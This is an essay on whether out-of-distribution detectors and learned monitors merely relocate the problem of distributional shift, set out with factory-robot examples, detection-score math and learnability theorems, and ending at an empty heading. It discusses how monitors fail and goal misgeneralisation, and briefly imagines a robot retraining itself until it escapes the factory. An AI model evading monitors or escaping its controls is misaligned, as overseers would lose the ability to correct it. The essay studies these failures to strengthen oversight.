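# The detector regress: whether out-of-distribution detectors only move the problem of distributional shift

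## Distributional shift, detection and abstention

Distributional shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning model was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. It is a long-standing worry in AI safety because developers test and correct a model's behaviour mostly on inputs that resemble its training data, and good behaviour there may not carry over to other inputs. One response is to add a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs so that the system can stop or ask for help. However, most detectors are themselves trained, so the same worry applies to them and to any further detector added to check them.

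### Training and deployment

It is convenient to treat a model's training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, in which some inputs are common, some rare and some absent. The inputs that arrive in use come from a deployment distribution. Most learning methods assume that the two are the same, which Yang, Zhou and colleagues, in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), call the closed-world assumption. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the training distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from some other one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, write the deployment distribution as a mixture:

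$$D = (1-\pi)\,D_{\text{in}} + \pi\,D_{\text{out}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of OOD inputs. The training sample comes from $D_{\text{in}}$ alone. Nobody knows $\pi$ in advance or, more seriously, has a description of $D_{\text{out}}$.

An online discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, describes a humanoid robot that works on a factory floor under a learned controller. The robot has practised its tasks in simulation, including picking up dropped parts. The factory then installs a kind of machine that was not in the robot's training.

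The new machine is an instance of semantic shift, a change in what the inputs are. If the robot's vision system sorts machines into presses, lathes and conveyor belts, every label it can give the new machine will be wrong. Covariate shift changes how the inputs look but not their correct labels. When the factory dims its lamps at night, for example, a press looks different but is still a press. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$, the distribution of correct labels given the input, stays the same. The two shifts can occur together, as when the new machine first runs on a night shift, so *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. We usually want a model to keep answering correctly under covariate shift, but a classifier with a fixed list of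 labels cannot do so under semantic shift, and the best it can do is decline to answer.

Behaviour learned in training can fail to carry over because training adjusts a model until it does well on the training examples, and many different rules do equally well on those. Suppose that no machine in the simulator had a moving blade near its parts tray. Then "reach for any part in a tray" and "reach for a part when the way is clear" produce identical behaviour in training, and the training signal favours neither. At a machine with a blade in the way, a model that had learned the first rule would still reach for the part, while one that had learned the second would not.

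The robot might fumble in a new situation, or, more seriously, it might keep its skill and use it to pursue the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation. The discussion begins with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that an actively harmful failure must use machinery that already ran during training, since training never shaped anything else into intelligent behaviour. One participant conjectured from this that a model too far from its training to be aligned will also be too far from it to act intelligently. Another rejected the inference because the same machinery may run in the new situation without serving the same goal, let alone the one the designers intended. The rejection seems logically right, but how often capable models fail in this way is an empirical question, and the participants had only toy experiments to cite.

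A simple reply is that the system should shut down in a controlled way when an input lies outside the training distribution. In one participant's example, a robot chases a dropped part and opens the emergency exit. Daylight, sky and distant buildings fill its cameras, a detector registers that these resemble nothing in training, and control passes to a simpler system that stops the hardware. Declining to act on a flagged input is called abstention, which also covers gentler measures such as handing control to a human driver. Abstention is attractive because the robot does not need to understand the new machine. It only has to recognise that the machine is new, which looks easier than behaving well around it. However, abstention requires a safe fallback, and stopping is safer for a robot on a factory floor than for a car in the fast lane.

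### Scores and thresholds

A detector assigns each input $x$ a number $S(x)$, higher for less familiar inputs, and flags the input when $S(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$. (Some authors reverse the sign.) The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the detector flags. The miss rate is the share of inputs it should flag that it lets through, and recall is one minus the miss rate.

Suppose the robot receives 10,000 ordinary inputs and 100 unfamiliar ones. Let the scores of the ordinary inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of the unfamiliar inputs the same curve centred on 2. The expected results are these:

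| Threshold $t$ | False alarms (of 10,000) | Misses (of 100) | False-alarm rate | Recall | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,587 | 16 | 15.9% | 84% | 5% |
| 2 | 228 | 50 | 2.3% | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 13 | 84 | 0.1% | 16% | 55% |

Raising $t$ leads to fewer unnecessary stops but more misses. No threshold eliminates both, because the curves overlap, and only a better score would separate them. The last column also depends on how rare out-of-distribution inputs are. At $t = 2$ the false-alarm rate is low, but more than four in five stops are unnecessary because ordinary inputs are a hundred times as common.

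Researchers often summarise a score's performance across all thresholds by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which anything above 0.9 is excellent. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 0.92, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it misses 63 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs.

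The usual method of choosing the threshold $t$ requires only ordinary inputs. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for conversations with large language models and set each threshold so that exactly 1% of safe, familiar conversations exceeded it. Anyone with ordinary data can do the same before deployment. But measuring the miss rate requires unfamiliar inputs, and a sample of one unfamiliar kind gives the miss rate only for that kind.

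### Four common scores

Every score combines quantities estimated from training inputs with a rule that a designer chose. The estimates may be poor on other inputs, and the rule is in effect a guess about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones.

Maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, needs nothing beyond the classifier itself. The network's last layer produces one number per class, the logits $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities,

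$$p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}},$$

and the detector takes the largest. Logits of 5, 1 and 0 for press, lathe and belt give a top probability of 0.98, while logits of 2, 1.5 and 1 give only 0.51. With $S(x) = -\max_k p_k$, a hesitant classification counts as unfamiliar. Training supplies every weight in the network, but it chose those weights to tell presses from lathes and belts, with no regard to anything else. The link between hesitation and unfamiliarity is the designer's. It is only a tendency: Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, though genuine digits tended to score higher still.

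The Mahalanobis score looks one step further back, at the network's internal features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, run each training input through a finished classifier and record the activations $f(x)$ of the layer before the logits. They compute the mean $\mu_c$ of these vectors for each class $c$, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, common to all classes, which describes how the vectors scatter around their means. A new input's score is its distance to the nearest class:

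$$S(x) = \min_c\,(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each departure from the mean by the usual spread in that direction. If two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, an input 2 units from the mean along the first scores $2^2/4 = 1$, while an input the same distance away along the second scores $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

The network, the means and the covariance all come from data here, but the designer picks the layer and assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Lee and colleagues motivate this assumption by noting that Gaussian classes with a common covariance lead to a softmax classifier. Features with other distributions can lead to one too, so the Gaussian form remains an assumption, though it worked well in their tests. Features carry more information than logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that any component of the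 feature vector that the final weights ignore has no effect on the output. But the features were learned from presses, lathes and belts, and they may not capture a property that never helped to separate these.

A detector can also model the inputs directly. An autoencoder pairs an encoder network $h$, which compresses the input into a short code, with a decoder network $g$, which rebuilds the input from the code. Training minimises the rebuilding error on familiar inputs, and the score is the same error on the input being tested, $S(x) = \lVert x - g(h(x))\rVert^2$. This was the detector proposed for the factory robot, because a code fit for factory scenes was expected to rebuild open sky with a large error. A sceptical participant answered that a new machine might compress perfectly well. The data determine both networks, while the designer chooses the length of the code and the measure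 of error.

Generative models of another type assign each input a probability density $p(x)$, and the natural score is $-\log p(x)$. It sounds like the principled choice. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, explain why it is less so than it sounds. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are proportional to

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{OOD})}{p(x)},$$

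and a model of familiar data supplies only the denominator. They use a one-dimensional example in which familiar inputs centre on 0 and OOD inputs on 2, both with standard deviation 1. The points $x = 2$ and $x = -2$ have the same density under the familiar distribution, so the density score treats them alike. Yet the ratio is about 7.4 at $x = 2$ and about 0.0025 at $x = -2$. The missing numerator is a description of the unfamiliar inputs, which is exactly what nobody has. A designer who scores by density alone has tacitly filled it in, in effect by supposing it constant.

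For text the usual density score is perplexity. A language model assigns each token (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the tokens before it, and for a text of $T$ tokens

$$S(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

If every token has probability 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on the safe conversations in their training set and scored new conversations by their perplexity. The model's parameters come from data, both the fine-tuning set and the much larger body of text used for pretraining, but averaging over tokens is the designer's choice. Averaging keeps long texts from scoring as unusual merely because they are long, but it also dilutes brief oddities. One token of probability 1/1000 among ninety-nine of probability 1/4 raises the perplexity only from 4 to about 4.2. The threshold can also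 cause false alarms. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), a filter whose threshold was the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

All four scores are meant to measure unfamiliarity, but the factory needs to know whether the robot will do something wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a model can be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct. Unlike the training distribution, which depends only on the data, the scope depends on the particular model and changes with retraining. A robot that works faultlessly under the dimmed lamps is outside its training distribution but inside its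 scope, so stopping it loses production needlessly. A robot that misreads the position of a part on a familiar press is inside its distribution but outside its scope, and an OOD detector that works exactly as intended will let the error through.

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector by using known labels to flag every OOD image and no others. They tested it on 54 combinations of three standard image datasets, nine kinds of OOD data for each, and two network designs. When the OOD images came from new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors. The rest were mistakes on ordinary test images. The detector did worse still on covariate shift and on adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause errors. Better OOD detection could not fix these shortfalls, because the simulated detector was already perfect.

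The experiment had to assume a clear boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, but the same work gives reason to doubt that one exists. Brightening a set of test photographs by a factor of 2 lowered one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%. It is not obvious whether the brightened photographs are OOD, though it is clear which ones the classifier got wrong.

A detector can also flag inputs that the model handles well. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) tested a model trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable on reviews of businesses. Perplexity separated the two sources almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.987, but the model was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, compared with 93.8% of the film reviews. Abstaining on the business reviews would have discarded answers as accurate as those on the film reviews.

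Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) likewise objects that many researchers promise to catch failures but then measure the detection of shift. This advice is hard to fault for benchmarks, but it helps less with the new machine, because counting a model's errors requires inputs with known correct answers, and nobody has those for a machine they didn't anticipate. Designers still use unfamiliarity as a stand-in for error partly because they can estimate it without such inputs.

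A detector that uses unfamiliarity as a stand-in for failure can raise false alarms on harmless inputs. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from their monitors' training set. A safety classifier combined with a Mahalanobis detector flagged 98.4% of them. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the detector's training data, the combination flagged 7.6%, and its recall on real failures did not change. This fix was easy because they already had such conversations and could tell that they were harmless.

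## The argument that a detector only moves the problem

The factory's engineers want a detector because they cannot be sure how the robot will behave around a new machine. But they build the detector from the same factory scenes, so they cannot be sure how it will behave around the new machine either. In general form, the argument runs as follows:

1. We cannot trust a learned model on inputs from outside its training distribution.
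2. A detector is a learned model.
3. We need the detector precisely for inputs from outside the training distribution.
4. So we cannot trust the detector where we need it.
5. A further detector, added to catch what the first one misses, is also a learned model, and we need it for the same inputs. So we cannot trust it either, and the same goes for every detector after it.

The argument also applies to other learned overseers. Developers who cannot watch everything an AI agent does might have a second AI system monitor it, but if that system misgeneralises, they still lack reliable oversight of the agent.

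### The dispute over the autoencoder

The sceptical reply to the autoencoder proposal in *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* contains most of this argument. If a model's abilities can carry over to unfamiliar inputs when its good behaviour does not, an autoencoder's ability to compress can carry over too. In the reply's example, a robot that has never worked alongside another AI encounters a new machine with AI features. If the machine looks and moves ordinarily enough, the autoencoder might generalise to it too well and give it a low score. The detector would then raise no warning, even if the robot pursued the wrong goal around the machine.

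The reply also anticipated the defence that a designer could make the code so short that the training scenes cover nearly every possible code. With 10 bits, for instance, there are only 1,024 codes, and the robot could practise on hundreds of scenes for each. But the new machine would still receive one of these codes, perhaps one that had always stood for a conveyor belt. If the machine resembles a belt closely enough, the rebuilding error stays small, even though the robot has practised often with that code but never with the machine.

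The proposal's defender answered with a second test. The robot would predict its next sensor readings, compare them with the actual readings, and add up the errors over time. If the total rose far above its usual level in simulation, the robot would stop. This test uses evidence that a single image lacks, since a machine that looks like a belt may not move like one. The defender admitted being unsure how to add up the errors robustly. A more basic difficulty is that a robot with the wrong goal may still predict accurately. If it has learned to reach for any part in a tray, it can correctly predict that its arm will knock over whatever stands in the way.

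The same commenter suggested adding the badly predicted scenes to the robot's training, but wanted humans to authorise each update. Otherwise the robot could freeze at the factory door, train on the outdoors and walk a little further, repeating this until it had escaped. With the approval step, the chain ends with a person's judgement rather than another detector.

### Three different claims

The claim that a detector "only moves the problem" may mean that the detector can fail, that it fails on the same inputs as the model it guards, or that no finite chain of detectors gives a guarantee. People often treat these as one claim, although each needs different evidence.

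Hardly anyone would deny that a detector can fail. But harm requires a joint failure, in which the robot acts wrongly and the detector stays silent. Suppose that the robot mishandles 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar inputs and the detector misses 100 of the 1,000. The number of harmful cases depends on how the two sets overlap:

| Inputs the detector misses | Mishandled and missed |
|---|---|
| Only inputs the robot handles well | 0 |
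| A random selection | About 20 |
| Only inputs the robot mishandles | 100 |

The detector prevents half of the 200 errors even in the bottom row. It would be worthless only if it missed every input that the robot mishandles.

How much a detector helps therefore depends mainly on whether it fails on the same inputs as the model. The five-step argument does not establish that it does, because its conclusion is only that we lack grounds for trusting the detector. There are other reasons to expect some overlap. For example, if a detector uses the robot's own internal features and those features do not register a blade, the detector will miss the blade and the robot will reach past it. We would need experiments to measure how large the overlap is in practice.

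The fact that every detector can fail does not prove the claim about guarantees either. Suppose a camera-based detector misses only machines that look familiar, and a microphone-based one misses only machines that sound familiar. If no dangerous machine both looks and sounds familiar, the pair misses nothing dangerous. However, someone would have to know that no such machine exists, and recordings of the old machines cannot establish it. The argument therefore supports only a claim about assurance, which is that adding detectors of the same kind does not by itself prove that the stack has no gaps. This can be true even if the stack fails once in a million inputs, or never fails.

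### Testing the premises

The premise that we cannot trust learned models off their training distribution could mean that such models will go wrong there, which is often false. The film-review classifier, for example, was as accurate on reviews of businesses as on reviews of films. The premise could also mean only that good results in training do not by themselves justify confidence elsewhere. This weaker reading seems right and is enough for the argument, but the argument then shows only that we lack a reason to count on the detector around the new machine, where it may still work very well. Confidence also comes in degrees, so an engineer might reasonably expect more of a detector under dimmed lamps than around a machine with its own AI.

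Most detectors, including the four common scores, are learned at least in part. But a switch that cuts the power when the robot's arm crosses a line on the floor has no training distribution, so the argument as stated does not apply to it. A related worry does apply, because the people who built the simulator did not foresee the new machine, and the engineer who drew the line may not have foreseen it either.

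The most doubtful step combines the premise about learned models with the premise about where we need the detector. "Training distribution" means the detector's data in the first and the robot's data in the second, and the two can differ. A developer might collect pictures of a hundred unusual machines and train the detector to flag them, without teaching the robot to work near any of them. Those machines are then out-of-distribution for the robot but in-distribution for the detector, so it no longer follows that we cannot trust the detector. Feng and colleagues made a similar repair when they added the 20 Swahili conversations to their detector's data, though these taught the detector what to let through rather than what to flag. The argument fully applies only to kinds of unfamiliarity that nobody anticipated, which are the kinds that worry people most.

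Another detector may have the same problem as the first, depending on its design. A second network trained on the same scenes will probably fail on the same inputs. A detector that reads different sensors isn't guaranteed to work either, but it is less likely to fail in the same cases.

### Whether detection is the easier task

The main reply to the regress is that detecting unfamiliar things may be easier than acting well around them, which is also what made abstention attractive. The detector can apply the same label, "unfamiliar", to every new thing. Similarly, a shop assistant can refuse a banknote from a country she has never heard of without knowing what it is worth. If detection is easier in this way, we need not distrust the detector just because we distrust the robot around the new machine.

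This argument is clearly right in part. A detector that stored every training input and flagged anything not identical to one of them would never miss an unfamiliar input, and it would not have to generalise. But camera images almost never repeat exactly, so this detector would stop the robot constantly. A usable detector has to let new but ordinary images through, so it must disregard some differences, such as a worker's new jacket or a part lying at a slightly different angle.

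If the detector ignores a kind of difference, it can miss a dangerous change of that kind. A blade beside the parts tray may change fewer pixels than the jacket does. To stop the robot for the blade but not for the jacket, the detector must separate differences that matter to the robot's task from those that do not, which is part of what the robot would need to know to act well. The shop assistant has the same difficulty with a good forgery. Detection is easier in that the same verdict serves for everything unfamiliar, but deciding what counts as unfamiliar may require some of the knowledge whose absence made the robot unsafe.

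For the reply to work, several things would have to be true:

- Ordinary inputs share some property that dangerous unfamiliar inputs lack.
- The detector measures this property, although it may never have had a dangerous example to learn from.
- New ordinary inputs have the property too, or else false alarms make the system useless.
- Where the detector still misses something, the model mostly behaves well anyway.

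The open emergency exit plausibly meets these conditions. A crude measure can distinguish daylight and open sky from every indoor scene, and ordinary factory work never produces either. The machine that looks like a conveyor belt may fail the first two. Whether detection is easier therefore depends on the kind of shift. It is partly a mathematical question whether any learning method can meet the conditions without knowing the kind of shift in advance.

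### The regress of verifiers

A similar regress arises in mathematics and software engineering. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) collects several statements of it, including quotations from Calude and colleagues and from MacKenzie. Calude and colleagues point out that whoever checks a proof may make a mistake, so another agent must check the checker, and so on until "one runs out of agents who could check the proof", and all of them could have been wrong. MacKenzie raised the problem for computer-checked proofs. If we accept only what a machine has formally verified, we should demand a formal verification of the verifying software too. He compared this to Juvenal's question of who will guard the guards. Having a verifier check itself does not solve the problem, because a fault in it could lead it to certify itself as correct.

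Yampolskiy concludes that further checking raises the probability that a proof is correct but never makes it certain. The chain of verifiers typically ends with a single human, whom nobody knows how to verify. Mathematicians still sensibly check proofs, because a second reader can be useful without providing a final guarantee. But the increase in probability depends on the checkers making different mistakes, so ten readers who all learned the same false lemma from the same textbook add little to one.

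The comparison with detectors is imperfect because a proof checker applies the same explicit rules of inference to new theorems as to old ones. It may have bugs, but we have no general reason to expect them to show up mainly on unfamiliar theorems. Yampolskiy also lists verifiers for problems in the class NP, where an algorithm can quickly confirm a proposed solution when given suitable evidence, even if finding the solution might take far longer. Checking a completed sudoku is an example, but it relies on the rules of the game, and the factory's detector has no comparable rule that defines a dangerous novelty. The regress of verifiers therefore supports the claim that finite chains give no guarantee, but it is little evidence about whether detectors fail where models do.

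### Vicious and harmless regresses

An infinite regress does not always count against the view that generates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* gives the example of the natural numbers, where every number has a successor and few people find this troubling. In its example of a suspicious regress, Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on without end. Anne now has a bag of sugar, but nobody has one fewer, and where it came from is never explained.

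The detector regress resembles the sugar example if our only reason to trust a detector is that another trusted detector checks it, because trust would then be borrowed at every step. An example from Graham Priest, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, may fit even better. In it, each object in an endless sequence is active only if the next one makes it so. It is consistent for all of them to be active and also for none to be, and nothing within the sequence determines which. Similarly, if each detector in an endless chain is dependable exactly when the next one is, the whole chain may be dependable or none of it.

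But trust need not work like this. The philosopher Bob Hale calls an explanation transmissive when one thing has a property partly because something else has it and passes it on, as Breanna passes on the sugar. Peter Klein denies that justification has to be transmissive. One proposition can be a reason for another simply because it makes the other more probable. We may still ask why we should believe the first proposition, but the support it gives the second does not depend on the answer.

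Suppose that engineers test a detector on 500 machines that were not in its training data, and it flags 490. The test gives them confidence in it without a second detector. They still face the serious question of whether the next machine will resemble those 500, but another detector of the same kind would not answer it. Nor would a second detector make the first more reliable, since the first one's error rate depends on how it works and which inputs it receives. Independent evidence about the detectors already in place therefore makes the regress fairly harmless, though it remains vicious for anyone who hopes to certify detectors with other detectors.

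In *What's Wrong with Infinite Regresses?*, Nolan (2001) argues that some regresses can be judged vicious only by weighing their overall advantages and disadvantages. This fits the engineering case fairly well, because nobody will build an infinite chain of detectors, and even in a finite chain, adding another detector may do more harm through unnecessary stops than good by preventing errors.

### Supervisors and undecidability

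The preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes a much stronger claim. It considers a tower of systems in which $M_1$ supervises $M_0$, $M_2$ supervises $M_1$, and so on. It claims that the same undecidability reappears at every level, so no finite tower can certify that $M_0$ will stay safe.

The proof rests on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about programs. A program may run forever on some inputs, so the function it computes is called partial. Call a property $P$ of such functions non-trivial if some computable functions have it and others lack it. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has $P$. To see why, let $P$ be some notion of safe behaviour, and suppose that a program that never answers lacks $P$ and that some computable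 function $q$ has it. Given any program $x$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that first runs $x$ on $w$ and, if that run finishes, computes $q$. The new program has $P$ exactly when $x$ halts on $w$, so an algorithm that decided $P$ would also decide whether arbitrary programs halt, which Turing proved impossible.

Gumbau Mezquita then applies the theorem to systems that rewrite themselves. Let $\Phi^*$ be the effect of one round of self-modification, so that a system that computed $g$ now computes $\Phi^*(g)$. Consider the functions whose status with respect to $P$ survives the change:

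$$Q = \{\, g : g \in P \iff \Phi^*(g) \in P \,\}$$

If the modification makes some safe program unsafe, and the program that never answers is unsafe both before and after the change, then $Q$ is non-trivial. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can then decide for an arbitrary program whether the modification will change its status.

A supervisor that can represent everything a general program might do must be a general program too, and if it also rewrites itself, its own future correctness is undecidable in the same way. Adding another supervisor to check it creates the same problem, so the top supervisor in any finite tower remains uncertified. A simpler supervisor that inspects only some inputs will miss a modification that does harm only on the others.

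The proof has gaps. The set $Q$ includes programs that are unsafe both before and after the change, because their status stays the same. Gumbau Mezquita nevertheless infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. This does not follow, as an example in the preprint shows. In it, $P$ is the property of giving an answer on every input, and the modification removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every program with $P$ loses it, so an algorithm that always predicts the loss is always right. The argument for the tower has a similar gap. It needs a result about the property of supervising correctly, but it uses a theorem about $P$, the property the supervisor is meant to check. Stronger assumptions about the modifications could probably repair both steps, but this is a preprint by a single author, and neither step should be treated as settled.

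Even a repaired theorem would have limited bearing on detectors. It would rule out a single procedure that gives the right verdict on every program, but we could still prove things about particular programs, and for many of them this is easy. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can settle any fixed, finite case, though the search may be impractical, and treats whether a given deployed system ever fails as an empirical question. The detector on the factory floor is probably a frozen network that takes images of a fixed size and always returns a score. It does not rewrite itself or run forever, so the assumptions of the tower theorem do not hold for it. It also has a more modest job than the supervisors in the tower, because it examines each input as it arrives and does not have to certify in advance what the robot would do on all of them.

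The practical question about a stack is usually its error rate, such as whether it lets through 3 harmful inputs in 1,000 or 300 in 1,000. Rice's theorem has no bearing on that rate. In the preprint's discussion of statistical testing, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a changing system that, at every stage, passes every test so far and fails on the next input. The construction shows that such a system is possible, but Gumbau Mezquita does not claim that one is likely to arise by accident. Rice's theorem also applies to handwritten programs, so it cannot explain why learned detectors would be especially doubtful on unfamiliar inputs.

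### A stack as a single model

We can state the regress without any tower. Let $f$ be a model that gives an answer in $Y$ for each input in $X$, and let $d_1,\dots,d_k$ be detectors that output 1 to flag an input and 0 to let it pass. Write $\bot$ for abstention. The whole stack computes

$$F(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } d_1(x) = \dots = d_k(x) = 0,\\ \bot & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

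This is one function from inputs to answers, with abstention as an extra possible answer. Training data and designers' choices determine it, just as they determine $f$. If we distrust $f$ on unfamiliar inputs merely because it is a learned model, we should distrust $F$ for the same reason, however many detectors it contains. The apparently endless series of problems therefore reduces to the single question of whether we can train a model to abstain when it should.

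However, $F$ has a structure that an arbitrary model lacks. Let $E(f)$ be the set of inputs on which $f$ answers wrongly. Then

$$E(F) = E(f) \cap \{x : d_1(x) = \dots = d_k(x) = 0\} \subseteq E(f).$$

A new detector can remove wrong answers but cannot add any, although it also makes the stack abstain on some inputs that $f$ would have got right. This argument assumes that abstention does no harm and that nothing else changes, including how people use the system. If the factory's managers remove a safety fence because the robot now has a detector, the robot may meet dangerous inputs more often. Under these assumptions, a detector does more than move the problem, because it can reduce the number of errors even without any assurance about those that remain.

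A detector that flags every input would reduce the errors to zero, but the robot would never move. Since a stack can be made safe this way, the regress argument would have to show that no stack can be both safe and useful on unfamiliar inputs. A theorem showing this for every function from $X$ to $Y \cup \{\bot\}$ would cover all finite stacks, whereas a theorem about one training method would cover only the stacks that method can produce.

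## What theorems say about detecting unknown kinds of shift

If no input is both ordinary and out-of-distribution (OOD), some function flags exactly the OOD inputs, so no theorem could show that every possible stack of detectors fails. The difficulty is finding that function. The relevant theorems are therefore about learning algorithms, and they establish when an algorithm can find a good detector from ordinary examples alone.

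### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose the robot's detector receives only one number, the height in metres of the object in front of it. The training objects are trays up to 1 metre tall and presses between 2 and 3 metres tall, so the training inputs fill the intervals $[0,1]$ and $[2,3]$. Then an object 1.5 metres tall arrives.

In world A, one in 100,000 of the factory's ordinary inputs is a trolley between 1 and 2 metres tall, and the OOD inputs are machines 5 metres tall. In world B, nothing ordinary is between 1 and 2 metres tall, and every OOD input is a new machine in that range. A training set of 1,000 inputs from world A has a probability of $0.99999^{1000}$, or about 99%, of containing no trolley, in which case it looks exactly like a training set from world B.

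A rule fitted to such data must treat the new object the same way in both worlds. Flagging the object is wrong in world A, and accepting it is wrong in world B. Choosing at random does not help, because a rule that flags the object with probability $q$ errs with probability $q$ in world A and $1-q$ in world B, so in one of them it errs at least half the time. A training set of a million inputs would almost certainly include trolleys, but the same argument applies if we make trolleys rarer.

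However, wrongly accepting inputs between 1 and 2 metres is worse than wrongly flagging them. Flagging them all causes one unnecessary stop per 100,000 ordinary inputs in world A, while accepting them all misses every new machine in world B. An engineer who knew only this should flag everything in the gap. The problem becomes serious when there are so many possible gaps that flagging them all would stop the robot constantly, or when the same input can be either ordinary or OOD.

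### Learnability and overlap

Fang and colleagues made the question precise with a definition from learning theory. A domain consists of an ordinary distribution, an OOD distribution and the share $\pi$ of OOD inputs. The domain space is the set of domains that might turn out to be the real one, and the hypothesis space $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of detectors the algorithm can return, such as all neural networks of a certain size. In the simplest case a detector only accepts or flags, and its risk in a domain $D$ is its expected share of wrong verdicts:

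$$R_D(h) = (1-\pi)\,R^{\text{in}}_D(h) + \pi\,R^{\text{out}}_D(h)$$

Here $R^{\text{in}}_D$ is the false-alarm rate and $R^{\text{out}}_D$ is the miss rate. OOD detection is learnable if there is an algorithm $A$ and a sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain in the space,

$$\mathbb{E}_S\Big[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h\in\mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n),$$

where $S$ is a sample of $n$ ordinary inputs. The algorithm has to approach only the best detector in $\mathcal{H}$, which need not be perfect, but it has to do so at the same guaranteed rate in every domain. In ordinary supervised learning, a guarantee of this kind can hold for all distributions, since the training and test inputs come from the same one. Here $S$ contains no OOD inputs, so it carries no information about $\pi$ either.

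If $\pi$ could take any value, the returned detector must be nearly optimal for all of them at once. Fang and colleagues derive from this a necessary condition, which they call the linear condition. For every $\pi$ from 0 up to but not including 1,

$$\inf_{h} R_D(h) = (1-\pi)\inf_{h} R^{\text{in}}_D(h) + \pi\inf_{h} R^{\text{out}}_D(h).$$

This holds when a single detector can come as close as we like to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate. If the designer knows both distributions and only $\pi$ is unknown, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

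Overlap between the distributions breaks the condition. Say that 10% of ordinary inputs and 50% of OOD inputs have a height of exactly 1.5 metres, and that a detector can tell all the others apart. Accepting 1.5 gives a false-alarm rate of 0 and a miss rate of 50%. Flagging it gives a false-alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 0. The better choice depends on $\pi$:

| Share of OOD inputs | Risk if 1.5 is accepted | Risk if 1.5 is flagged |
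|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.9% |
| 50% | 25% | 5% |

Even with unlimited ordinary data, we could not tell which row applies. Fang and colleagues prove that if a hypothesis space contains two detectors that flag different inputs, detection is not learnable over the space of all domains. They also prove that when $\pi$ is unknown, a single domain with overlap is enough to make detection unlearnable for common types of neural network that separate one ordinary class from everything else.

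This argument depends on not knowing $\pi$. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) points out that detection can be learnable in some spaces with overlap if the designer knows how common OOD inputs will be. But not knowing $\pi$ isn't the only difficulty. Fang and colleagues have a similar impossibility theorem for AUROC, which does not depend on $\pi$. For example, two heights might both occur among ordinary inputs. If all OOD inputs have one of these heights, the best score ranks that height as the most suspicious. No score can do this for both heights, and the ordinary data do not favour either.

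Fang and colleagues show that detection is often not learnable even when overlap is ruled out. Their theorem uses the VC dimension of a hypothesis space, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its detectors can split into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary supervised learning with two classes, but not for detection over all non-overlapping domains if each input is flagged by at least one detector and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size usually meet these conditions when the inputs are continuous.

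### Why separation may not be enough

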